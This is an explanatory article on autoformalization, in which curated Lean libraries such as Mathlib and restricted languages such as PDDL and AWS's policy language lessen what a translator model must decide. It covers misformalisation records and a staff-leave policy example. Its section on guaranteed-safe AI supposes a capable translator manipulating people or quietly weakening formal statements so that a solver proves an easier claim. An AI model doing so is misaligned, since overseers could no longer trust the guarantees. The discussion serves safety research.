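# Using curated formal libraries and restricted languages in place of a capable translator model

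## How translation works when the expertise sits in a library

A formal solver is a program that searches for a proof, plan or design that answers an exactly stated problem. The problem must be written in a formal language, in which every well-formed expression has a single meaning that a machine can process. People state their problems in ordinary words, so someone or something has to translate them. Specialists can do this by hand, but it is slow. Researchers who automate the translation for mathematics have called it autoformalization since 2018, and they now mostly use large language models to do it.

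Translation requires less trust in the model if experts settle the hard decisions beforehand. They can write a field's definitions once, review them and collect them for reuse, or they can design a small language that can express only what the field needs. This leaves fewer decisions to the program that handles each request. Mathematics has a large collection of this kind in Mathlib, a community-reviewed library of definitions and theorems for Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software that mechanically checks the definitions and proofs people write in it.

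### From a request to a checked proof

The translator is the program or model that turns a request into a formal statement, meaning a claim or problem written in a formal language. The solver then searches for an answer. In mathematics the answer is a proof, and a proof checker rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. Users therefore don't have to trust the solver, however large and opaque it is.

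The same division of labour exists outside mathematics. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 papers on translation into formal languages and found this division in automated planning. A language model writes the problem in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which only describes problems, and a separate planner computes the sequence of actions.

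A theorem from elementary algebra, "a group of prime order is cyclic", illustrates the difficulties. A group is a collection of things with a way of combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few laws. For example, the rotations that bring a regular pentagon back onto itself form a group, where combining two rotations means doing one and then the other. The order of a group is the number of its elements, which is five here. A group is cyclic if one of its elements, repeated or undone often enough, produces all the rest, as the one-fifth turn does for the pentagon. A group of order four may not be cyclic. A rectangle that isn't a square has four symmetries (leaving it alone, flipping it horizontally, flipping it vertically, and giving it a half turn), and doing any of them twice brings back the start, so no single one produces the others. According to the theorem, this can't happen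 when the order is prime.

In Lean, with Mathlib's definitions to hand, the sentence becomes:

```lean
theorem prime_order_is_cyclic {G : Type*} [Group G] {p : ℕ}
    [Fact p.Prime] (h : Nat.card G = p) : IsCyclic G :=
  isCyclic_of_prime_card h
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `G` is a group, `p` is a prime number, `h` is the hypothesis that `G` has `p` elements, and the conclusion after the last colon is that `G` is cyclic. The final line is the proof, which here only cites a theorem already in Mathlib.

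The names and hypotheses match the source in Mathlib's *Cyclic groups*, which also has the full proof. The proof picks any non-identity element and shows that its powers fill the whole group, since a group of prime order has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself. The theorem has the same hypotheses in Mathlib's May 2026 documentation, but its file has moved to an address ending in `Cyclic.Basic`. Names can also differ between versions, and Mathlib for Lean 3, the previous version of the language, spells the predicate `is_cyclic`.

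This translation is shallow because it only selects and combines existing definitions. It still takes some knowledge of the library's conventions. `Fact` is a wrapper that lets Lean automatically find the proof that `p` is prime, and nothing in the English sentence corresponds to it. Loogle, a search tool for Lean libraries, lists the same wrapper around quite different claims, such as the claim that a vector space has dimension two.

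### What a translator would have to write without the library

Without Mathlib, the translator has to define a group as a set with an operation, an identity element, an inverse for every element, and the laws they satisfy. It also has to define "prime" and the number of elements in a set, including an infinite set. Mathlib's *Prime numbers* are the natural numbers from 2 upwards whose only divisors are 1 and the number itself, and a translator that omits the lower bound makes 1 a prime.

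The translator next has to define the powers of an element, including negative powers. Once groups and powers are defined, it can define "cyclic". Many of Mathlib's theorems about cyclic groups also treat the set of all powers of an element as a subgroup. To do the same in Lean, the translator must prove that the set contains the identity, the product of any two members, and the inverse of each member. Mathlib's *Subgroups generated by an element* proves these in three short lines, using the exponent zero for the identity, adding exponents for products, and negating them for inverses.

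Lean would accept a wrong version of each of these definitions, and even the prose accompanying a correct definition can be wrong. In a March 2026 copy of Mathlib, the introduction to the cyclic groups file describes a cyclic group as one whose elements all have the form g^n with n a natural number, while the Lean definition correctly allows n to be any integer. The two descriptions agree for finite groups. But under the English wording, the integers under addition, the most familiar infinite cyclic group, would not be cyclic, because repeatedly adding 1 never reaches −1. A translator that wrote its own definition from the English would have got it wrong.

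A worse slip is to put two phrases in the wrong order. "Cyclic" means that there is an element g such that every x is a power of g. Suppose the translator writes instead that for every x there is an element g of which x is a power:

```lean
theorem looks_right {G : Type*} [Group G] {p : ℕ}
    [Fact p.Prime] (h : Nat.card G = p) :
    ∀ x : G, ∃ g : G, x ∈ Subgroup.zpowers g :=
  fun x => ⟨x, Subgroup.mem_zpowers x⟩
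```

This is true of every group, because each x is the first power of itself. The proof takes one line and does not use the fact that p is prime. The checker is right to accept it, since it proves the formal statement, but that statement is not what the person asked about. A formal statement is faithful if it means what the person meant, and one that the checker accepts although it is not faithful is a misformalisation. A passed check guarantees that the proof is correct but gives no evidence on whether the statement is faithful.

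Mensfelt and colleagues define formalization relative to a criterion of semantic equivalence, which specifies when an informal and a formal expression mean the same thing. They separate this from a validation criterion, a test that a computer can run but that only approximates equivalence. In the papers they reviewed on ontologies (formal descriptions of the objects and relations in some domain), software checks the syntax automatically, while people check the meaning by hand or run queries against the result. The definition also allows one sentence to have several good formal versions, so comparing a translation with a single reference answer would not settle whether it is correct either.

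### Three places for the expertise

The knowledge of what "prime" and "cyclic" mean has to be stored somewhere, and one option is the translator's weights, the numbers that training sets inside a language model. A model that has learned enough algebra may well write all the definitions above correctly from scratch. But nobody can check what it knows by reading the weights, and it could get "cyclic" backwards on any new request.

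The expertise can also be stored in a curated library, a collection of formal definitions that people have reviewed and agreed to reuse. People can inspect the definition of `IsCyclic`, for example, and one careful review serves every later request that mentions cyclic groups. An error in the definition would also affect all of those requests.

Expertise can also go into the design of the language. A domain-specific language is a small formal language that can express only what one field needs, so many wrong statements cannot be written in it. This can leave the translator much less to do, as PDDL illustrates. A planning task in PDDL has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact and the possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and the problem file gives one starting state and one goal. In some of the systems that Mensfelt and colleagues reviewed, the language model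 writes both files, so it has to supply the knowledge of how the domain works. In others it fills in only fragments, such as the goal, and the domain knowledge comes from elsewhere.

A controlled natural language restricts what people write. It is a subset of ordinary language with a fixed grammar and vocabulary, so rules can translate it without a model. Its users learn to write "every group of prime order is cyclic" and not "prime-order groups are always cyclic". Some formal languages are already close to this. In the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, the theorem reads "card G is prime implies G is cyclic", where G is a finite group. The Lean version doesn't need the word "finite" because Mathlib's counting function `Nat.card` gives 0 for an infinite collection, and 0 is not prime. The two libraries handle infinite groups differently, and a translator has to follow the convention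 of the library it is writing for.

### Why some safety researchers want a weak translator and a strong solver

Fewer errors would be reason enough to move expertise out of the translator, but some people who work on AI safety have a further motive. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the chain above, the world model and the specification make up the formal statement, and a solver produces the certificate.

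Finding such certificates is very laborious, so the solver needs to be strong, and a strong AI system may itself be dangerous. To reduce this danger, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would be trained on mathematics and computer science and little about the rest of the world, and it would not learn to communicate with people beyond formalising statements and reasoning about them. They think this restricts its potential for seeking power. People would not have to understand the agent or its proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that was very hard to find.

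The translator cannot be isolated the way the solver is. It reads what people write, and the checker cannot verify that its formal statement matches what they meant. A highly capable translator with aims of its own could manipulate the people it talks to. It could also subtly change the formal statement to something easier or more to its liking, and the solver would then prove the changed version and the checker would pass it. A set of grammar rules can do neither, and a small model that picks from reviewed definitions has little room for either. The small model will make mistakes, but they should be the ordinary kind that testing can find. Pairing a simple translator with a strong solver is therefore appealing, but it only works if the library or the language supplies the expertise the translator lacks.

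Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on a weak translator. Their sketch of how to train the solver also uses language models for translation, and improves the translator and prover together. It counts a formalisation as correct if the prover can prove it and if it helps to prove other statements in the way its informal original does. The theorem with the phrases in the wrong order meets the first condition but would probably fail the second, because a claim that holds for every group is of little use in proving anything about groups of prime order. This check works for mathematics because a mathematical statement comes with published consequences to test it against, which a safety requirement for a hospital robot lacks.

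The main objection to the whole programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at some length, is that specifications of the real world are very hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world, so the definition needs a detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague at the edges. It can be replaced with a measurable proxy that usually accompanies it, but the proxy may stop matching harm once a powerful system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). This is a particular problem when a weak translator is paired with a strong solver, because a stronger solver will more reliably find any gap the translator has left between the formal statement and the intention.

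They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to this one. They also argue that a whole system can be easier to specify than its components. For example, engineers can state what a safe self-driving car does without being able to state what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. Some valuable properties are simple, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Better AI should also help by suggesting and criticising specifications, and by producing cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

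I find the simple properties the most convincing part. The comparison with other approaches is the least convincing, since it shows only that they have the same problem. Appealing to better AI gives up some of the benefit that using a weak translator was meant to provide.

 A system that only produces the disagreeing cases does at least leave the choice between them to a person.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme that grew out of the same ideas and now plans to use more AI for authoring. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann explains that AI progress was faster than anticipated in the first version, from early 2024. The programme therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and verification. It also gave up much of its hope for an early international consensus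 that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. She proposes that people and AI systems write world models and specifications together, moving back and forth between informal intent and formal text, and she does not ask for a weak translator. AI tools should help stakeholders state their goals, even when the knowledge involved is tacit or spread across several parties. They should also help with the audit by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

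The programme also puts expertise into language design. Ammann lists existing modelling languages, from differential equations to Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run side by side), and argues that building in any one of them would limit the applications too early. The programme instead aims to provide a common foundation on which experts can define and combine the languages their fields need. This is a plan, due to run until the end of 2027, and Ammann's thesis includes no measurements of how often people catch an unfaithful specification with such tools. She leaves open how much AI can help, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems turn out to be.

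The work a library leaves to the translator matters whether the translator is weak or strong. In the prime-order example, Mathlib defines "group", "prime" and "cyclic". The translator still has to interpret "a group" as every group, treat primality as a hypothesis and cyclicity as the conclusion, and interpret "order" as the number of elements in the group. Mathlib has a separate function, `orderOf`, for the order of a single element.

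A translator unfamiliar with a library's definitions can also misuse them, even when they are sound. For example, every group with fewer than six elements is commutative, meaning that the order in which one combines two elements makes no difference. A translator might render the condition word for word as `Nat.card G < 6`. But `Nat.card` is 0 for infinite groups, so the formal statement covers them too, and it is false because some of them are not commutative.

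Evaluating a curated library or restricted language means identifying which decisions it removes from the translator and which the translator must still make, however good the curation is.

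## Writing and checking the definitions

A translator can rely on a library's definitions only if the people who wrote them got them right, and Lean does not check whether a definition matches the intended concept. People who write definitions therefore follow a procedure meant to expose mistakes. They first choose how general the definition should be and what it should give in the cases that textbooks leave out. Then they write it, prove facts that should follow from it, try it on familiar examples and ask someone else to review it.

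### The definition of a perfectoid space

*Formalising perfectoid spaces* (Buzzard, Commelin and Massot, 2019) describes this work for an unusually hard definition. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2012 in arithmetic geometry, which applies geometry to questions about numbers, and won a Fields Medal in 2018 partly for them. The final Lean definition takes about ten lines. A space is perfectoid if every point lies in a region built from a perfectoid ring. A ring is a collection in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and a perfectoid ring also has a notion of nearness and meets four further conditions. But each term in those ten lines needs its own definition, and many of these need theorems before Lean will accept them. The effort took months and thousands of lines of code, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (mathlib community, 2019).

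Much of the work went into completion, which fills the gaps in a number system. Completing the rational numbers, for example, gives the real numbers. Undergraduate textbooks define completion using distances between points, but the rings in this theory don't always have a distance. Buzzard and colleagues therefore used the more general account by Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians.

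Bourbaki writes a hat over the name of a group for its completion, and within a few pages uses the hat for three slightly different constructions. Readers hardly notice because the results are the same up to relabelling, but Lean needs a single definition. The team found one by generalising a theorem about extending continuous functions. Bourbaki's version starts from a subset of a larger space, while the team's starts from any suitable map into the larger space whose image comes arbitrarily close to every point. With that theorem, and a condition relating the algebra to the notion of nearness, one construction covered all three uses. A translator that started again from the book for each request would have to notice the change of meaning every time.

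Some choices depend more on the software than on the mathematics. In Mathlib, a metric space, which is a set with a distance function, also carries its own topology (its notion of nearness) and a proof that the topology fits the distance. This is mathematically redundant, since the distance already determines the topology. But Lean's automatic search for structures treats two topologies as the same only if they agree by definition, and the redundant entry makes them agree on a product of two metric spaces. The textbook definition would be correct but would fit badly with the rest of the library.

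The main edge case was the inverse of zero. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, and Mathlib's convention is that the inverse of 0 is 0. Buzzard and colleagues first followed the textbook and inverted only non-zero elements, which worked but made every step slightly painful. They then adopted Mathlib's convention and required inversion to be continuous at every non-zero point, which is equivalent to the textbook condition.

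The team checked the general completion against Mathlib's existing real numbers, which were built from sequences of rationals. They listed the properties that any completion must have, proved that any two constructions with these properties are the same up to relabelling, and showed that both the old and the new constructions have them.

Trying an example exposed a flaw in the draft definition of a Huber pair, one of the building blocks. A Huber pair is a ring together with a suitable subring. The standard example is the p-adic numbers, a number system in which two numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference, together with the p-adic integers inside it. The draft contained no mathematical error, but it did not fit this example because it required a literal subring, and in Mathlib the p-adic integers are a separate type with a map into the p-adic numbers. The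 team changed the definition to require such a map instead.

The team never put the finished definition through the same test. Buzzard writes in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that the team constructed no perfectoid space except the empty one. The empty space is a weak test of the definition, because any condition of the form "every point has such a region" holds when there are no points. The team also had to choose between two natural topologies on the building blocks. Mathematicians know that these coincide and use whichever is convenient, but the team did not formalise the proof, which it expected to take months. For some versions of the definition in the literature, the match with the Lean definition therefore rests on a theorem that the team had only on paper.

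Review also affected the project's progress, because part of the work went into Mathlib itself, where maintainers must approve each change. At one point Lean could derive the same algebraic structure in two ways but did not treat the results as equal. Work on that part stalled for a week, until the maintainers merged a correction.

Because the definition is already in the library, the translator can write `PerfectoidSpace` instead of reproducing the thousands of lines behind it. This helps most with definitions like this one, where a model working from scratch would have to get a long chain of choices right and nobody would have time to read them.

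### Conventions that catch a translator out

A translator that uses existing definitions inherits their conventions. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 0 − 1 is 0. The sentence "n − 1 is less than n for every n" is true of the numbers people learn at school. Written for Lean's natural numbers it is false, and one line refutes it:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n :=
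  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The translator can repair the sentence by assuming that n is positive or by using the integers. If the false sentence is the goal, the solver cannot prove it, so the failure is at least visible. If it is a hypothesis, the solver can prove anything, because every conclusion follows from a false assumption.

Division in Lean can cause mistakes because dividing by zero gives 0 and dividing natural numbers rounds down, so one half becomes 0. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026), which describes a collection of research problems stated in Lean, gives an example. If a solver is asked to fill in the value of 1 / 2 * 2 and the type of number isn't fixed, it can answer 0, for natural numbers, or 1, for rationals, because Lean uses the answer to determine what the question means. The collection's maintainers now require contributors to declare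 the type of the answer separately, before the solver starts.

Library writers accept these oddities because they make theorems easier to use. Buzzard's standard example, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. With division by zero defined as 0, this holds for every c, so nobody has to prove that c is nonzero before using it. Sébastien Gouëzel adds the formula for changing variables in an integral. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so the formula still holds when the integral does not exist, because both sides are 0. The translator then has to spot the cases where the filler value changes the meaning.

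A function can also handle undefined values by returning either a value or a marker for "none", which Lean calls an `Option`. In a later thread of the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kenny Lau shows how to write division this way and asks people not to do it in Mathlib. Another contributor says that restricting the inputs instead is possible but annoying in practice. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021), Paulson objects to logics with a third truth value for undefined claims, arguing that they confuse mathematics with computation and would force mathematicians to give up classical logic.

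In the 2025 thread, Yury Kudryashov suggests a separate library on top of Mathlib whose statements would treat undefined values more as mathematicians do on paper, though he has no time to write it. This looks like the most useful of the proposals for a weak translator. The translator could write statements using this library, where "undefined" means what its users expect, while proofs could still use Mathlib's convenient conventions.

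An easier measure is to flag suspicious code automatically with a program called a linter. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that reports subtraction of natural numbers when no assumption of positivity is in scope. Running it requires no understanding of the request, and a small translator could use its warnings as well as a person could. However, it catches only the mistakes that somebody has programmed it to detect.

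### Junk theorems

*Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, by the mathematician James Hanson, collects fourteen consequences of such choices and is published on Reservoir, Lean's package index. All fourteen are formally verified theorems, and most would strike a mathematician as nonsense. In one, the third coordinate of a rational number is a bijection, an exact one-to-one pairing between two collections. Lean stores a rational number as a record whose third entry is a proof that the denominator is not zero. Such a proof is a function that would turn any proof that the denominator is zero into a proof of a contradiction. No proofs of either kind exist, so the function maps one empty collection to another, which makes it a bijection.

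Another entry gives the Riemann zeta function a finite value at 1, although it has no finite value there in ordinary mathematics. Hanson traces this to the convention for division and notes that people seem to regard the convention as best practice. He also shows that avoiding the convention does not remove the problem. Mathlib has a partial subtraction that returns "none" for two minus three, and its natural numbers extended with infinity use the same "none" to represent infinity. As a result, two minus three equals infinity.

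Hanson attributes the first ten theorems, and partly the twelfth, to particular definitions in Mathlib, and the rest to how Lean or type theory in general works. Only the last needs an extra axiom and a proof method that Mathlib bans, which together make the system inconsistent. The others cause no contradiction, but they become dangerous if a translator accidentally writes a statement whose truth depends on a filler value or on how Lean happens to store an object.

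Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested whether language models are misled by these theorems. They were building a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems and wanted to know which checks they could leave to a model. In separate conversations, they showed four models Hanson's snippets and asked either whether the code compiles or what it means. Each question accounted for 180 calls. They graded the explanations by hand from 0 to 2, according to whether the model had identified the trick.

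| Model | Average grade for the explanation (out of 2) | Said correctly that the code compiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.91 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.51 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 18% |

The better models almost always understood the trick but often still predicted that Lean would reject it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these two skills are separate. In their pipeline, Lean checks what compiles, while a second model and two human experts judge the meaning.

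Every snippet in the compilation test compiles, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the test cannot distinguish poor judgement from a general suspicion of strange code. The models' explanations are more relevant to translation, and they suggest that a model could be useful as a reviewer. But the code was visibly absurd, whereas a translator's mistakes usually look reasonable, as `n - 1 < n` does. Recognising an absurdity when asked about it is also easier than noticing one while writing.

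### How often reviewed statements are wrong

The Formal Conjectures repository, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, has one of the larger public records of such slips. The problems it formalises come from sources such as a list of Paul Erdős's questions, an encyclopaedia of number sequences and recent papers. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 the repository had 3,604 formalised statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalisations, about one for every seven statements.

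That ratio is not an error rate. One fix can repair several statements, one statement can need several fixes, and nobody has counted the errors that remain. Firsching and colleagues also count differently. They give 7,559 statements, of which 2,994 are supporting material such as tests, and they sort 291 fixed errors by kind:

| Kind of error | What happened | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The formaliser used a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a hypothesis | 140 | The statement fixes a graph's set of vertices in advance, when the problem lets one choose it |
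| Semantic | The formaliser overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 | A polynomial in Lean has a coefficient, 0, at every place beyond its degree |
| Implicit convention | The source omits something that experts assume | 23 | The source means all large N, and the statement covers every N |
| Reporting | The problem changed as later texts repeated it | 15 | "At most countably many colours" lost its "at most" |
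| Syntactic | Lean grouped an expression differently from what the writer intended | 9 | A bracket closes too late |
| Mathematical | The source itself is wrong | 1 | The source lacks an upper bound |

The first two kinds make up more than four fifths of the total. One of the semantic errors shows how harmless such a slip can look. A contributor wanted to define polynomials with only odd coefficients:

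```lean
def OddCoeffsWrong (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

def OddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The first version reads like the English, but no polynomial satisfies it, because every polynomial has the coefficient 0 beyond its degree, and 0 is even. Any claim that all such polynomials have some property would then be true simply because there are none. A single test, such as trying to prove that x + 1 qualifies, would have exposed the problem, and the maintainers now encourage contributors to include such tests with each new definition. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the repository's statements.

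Another semantic error came from using a correct library definition for the wrong purpose. An Erdős problem asks whether one can divide a group into non-overlapping shifted copies of subgroups, with the copies having different sizes. The formaliser used Mathlib's `Partition`. When its parts are subgroups, `Partition` requires only that together they *generate* the whole group, which is weaker than covering it. The fix was to write a new definition for this problem.

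Reviewers experienced in both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution before it enters the repository, and core Mathlib maintainers audited the initial collection before its release. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent submissions involve AI tools. Reviewers use language models to compare a statement with its source. They also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, on submissions before merging them, and it periodically attempts to prove and disprove statements across the repository. Firsching and colleagues report that people who inspect its results mostly find misformalisations.

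Some of these proofs are trivial. Erdős Problem 918 asks whether there is a graph with a certain infinite number of vertices that needs equally many colours, although its smaller subgraphs need only countably many. The wording in one early source is "at most countably many", but a later one drops the "at most", which would require exactly countably infinitely many. Under the later wording, if subgraphs may omit edges, the answer is trivially no, because deleting all the edges leaves a subgraph that needs only one colour. Commenters on the Erdős problems website found this solution. AlphaProof found a trivial solution for the version in which a subgraph must keep all the edges between its vertices.

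Problem 728 is the only case that Firsching and colleagues blame on the mathematics of the source. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than a fixed fraction ε of n and a + b larger than n by a certain margin. For any ε below 1, one can take a = n. Both products then equal n!b!, so the divisibility holds however large b is. The source left out an upper limit on a + b, and the corrected statement includes one.

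Flawed statements have also led to improvements in their sources. After several attempts to formalise Problem 978, missing conditions were added to the informal question. The maintainer of the Erdős website regularly adjusts problems in response to such findings.

A better estimate of the error rate comes from an audit of 100 statements that Firsching and colleagues drew at random from the supporting material and the problems already solved on paper. After release, they found that 14 were unfaithful, which they call a lower bound. Seven changed the meaning slightly but left a valid problem at least as hard as the intended one. Four were unprovable as written. Three were weaker than the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The rate among research problems is probably higher, because 43 of the 100 statements were tests or basic facts about definitions, which are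 short and usually come with proofs. In another project, an AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that Browning and colleagues had written by hand and reviewed.

### Shared errors and scattered errors

Another entry in the Formal Conjectures record concerns an incorrect definition of polynomial growth for groups. The growth of a group is the number of elements one can reach in at most n steps from a finite set of starting elements. It is polynomial if some bound C·n^d holds for every positive n. The contributor also required the bound at n = 0, where the count is 1, for the identity, but C·0^d is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore admitted only groups whose growth stays below a constant, which are the finite ones.

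In 1981 Mikhail Gromov proved the deep theorem that every group with polynomial growth contains a large subgroup that is, in a precise sense, nearly commutative. Under the flawed definition, the theorem would cover only finite groups, where the subgroup with one element satisfies the conclusion. A strong solver would prove this version in a few lines, and the checker would accept the proof.

The flaw could also be fixed in one place. The maintainers changed "for every n" to "for every n > 0", which corrected every statement about polynomial growth that uses the definition. Lean can also recheck stored proofs against the new definition, so a proof that depended on the flaw stops compiling. When a model writes new definitions for each request, there is no shared definition to fix. The model may repeat an error, since one that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again, but someone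 has to find each occurrence separately.

Flaws are also more likely to be caught in a shared library definition than in definitions written separately for each statement. Suppose a person checking a finished proof has a one in ten chance of noticing a flaw in the underlying definition. If fifty proofs rest on the same flawed definition and a different person checks each one independently, the chance that everyone misses the flaw is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. If each of the fifty statements instead has its own separate flaw, about 45 of the flaws go unnoticed. The assumption of independence is generous, because readers trained on the same textbooks overlook the same things. Even with independent checks, an average of nine proofs would get through before someone caught the shared flaw, which is tolerable in mathematics but might not be in a system that acts on the results.

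The advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because a fix reaches only those who update. Formal Conjectures publishes frozen versions so that researchers can compare results, and its maintainers correct errors only in the next version. Updating also carries risks, since a change in Mathlib can alter the meaning of a statement that nobody has edited.

A shared definition would also not prevent most of the recorded errors. Nearly half are misrepresentations, which concern quantifiers and hypotheses that someone chooses anew for each statement. Many of the semantic errors exist only because the formaliser was using Lean's or Mathlib's conventions, so a library removes some decisions and adds a few others. The record does not include how often Mathlib's own definitions are wrong, or how many errors the same contributors would have made without Mathlib, so it cannot be used to measure the net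 gain.

A strong solver that searches for loopholes can serve as an auditor if it runs early and people read what it finds. It works best on famous open problems, where a short proof is suspicious, so the maintainers inspect any claimed solution. A short proof of a routine requirement raises no suspicion, because everyone expects the requirement to be provable. The solver also misses errors. AlphaProof produced no disproofs in its benchmark runs on the 100 audited statements, although four were unprovable as written. Another seven were slightly wrong but no easier to prove, so they would have looked normal whether or not AlphaProof proved them.

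The three weakened statements are the ones that a solver looking for loopholes could exploit. A rate of three in a hundred has little effect on a benchmark score, but it matters more for a guarantee that depends on many statements at once. If each of thirty statements had an independent 3% chance of being too weak, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one was. The rate for safety specifications could be higher or lower than for Erdős problems, but review of the quality that Formal Conjectures receives would not be enough on its own.

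A proof of a flawed formal statement can still settle the intended problem. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an automated prover, to prove Erdős Problem 124 from a statement in the repository that turned out to have an unintended extra hypothesis. The proof never used that hypothesis, so it also holds for the intended statement.

The clearest benefit of vetted statements is that people settle them before a solver starts work. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a certain kind of geometric structure. Formal proofs of statements already in Formal Conjectures confirmed both. OpenAI also announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can break down in finite time. Its Lean version uses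 the repository's statement, changing only imports, labels and notation. Anyone who doubts one of these results can read a short statement and its definitions, which people wrote before they knew the answer.

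## Designing a restricted modelling language

A translator can still combine correct library definitions wrongly, as happened in many of the errors in Formal Conjectures. A restricted language prevents some of these mistakes by limiting what can be written. Its designer decides which kinds of object exist, what type each one has and which operations can combine them. Each restriction rules out some mistakes, but also some requests that people would want to make.

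Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services, uses a language of this kind to check chatbots' answers. A company uploads a policy document such as a staff handbook, and a language model translates it into formal rules, which people can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same language. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

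### What the language can and cannot express

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind the service. A later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the language's whole grammar in seven lines. A variable holds a whole number, a real number, a true-or-false value or one value from a fixed list. Expressions combine variables using arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A policy consists of declarations followed by rules.

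This is enough for some awkward problems. In one of their examples, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each, in blocks of five, and each credit counts as a dollar towards up to half the admission price, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies at the end. The question is whether a senior with $35.40 can get in during the low season. Without credits the total is $35.75, and credits seem not to help because they reduce the discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, both accepted the answer "no". The solver found that the senior could pay about $35.34 in total by buying 15 credits for $9.

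The grammar has no quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"), so it rules out the slip that turned "cyclic" into a property of every group by swapping two of them. An and colleagues left quantifiers out because policies meant for human readers rarely use complicated quantification. But a rule such as "no two members of a team may be away at once" cannot be translated directly, because a rule cannot range over a team of any size. The policy's author can add a true-or-false variable, `isTeammateAway`, and write rules about that. The solver will treat it as a bare fact, and only an English description will explain who counts as a teammate.

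Time causes the same difficulty. The rule "No second period of leave within six months" needs a variable such as `monthsSinceLastLeave`, which someone must calculate outside the language. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which applies an SMT solver to requirements for medical devices, also leaves languages for reasoning about time to future work.

The restriction makes problems easier for the solver, but some remain hard. The language allows variables to be multiplied together, and no algorithm can solve every such problem about whole numbers. The service returns "too complex" when an input exceeds its limits.

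### A staff-leave policy

The documentation for the service uses parental leave as a running example. A small policy built from its rules looks like this:

```lisp
(declare-datatype LeaveType
  ((PARENTAL) (MEDICAL) (BEREAVEMENT) (PERSONAL)))
(declare-const isFullTime Bool)
(declare-const tenureMonths Int)
(declare-const leaveType LeaveType)
(declare-const leaveDays Int)
(declare-const eligibleForParentalLeave Bool)

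(assert (>= tenureMonths 0))
(assert (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
            eligibleForParentalLeave))
(assert (=> (= leaveType PARENTAL) (>= leaveDays 60)))
```

Operators come before the things they combine, and `=>` means "if … then". Under the three rules, nobody has worked for a negative number of months, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave, and parental leave lasts at least 60 days.

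Each variable also has a written description of when the translator should use it. The first two below are shortened from AWS's examples of good descriptions.

| Variable | Description |
|---|---|
| `isFullTime` | True if the person mentions being full-time or working 40 or more hours a week. False for part-time work, reduced hours or fewer than 40 hours. |
| `tenureMonths` | Complete months of continuous employment. Convert years to months. 0 for new hires. |
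| `leaveType` | The one kind of leave that the person is asking for. |

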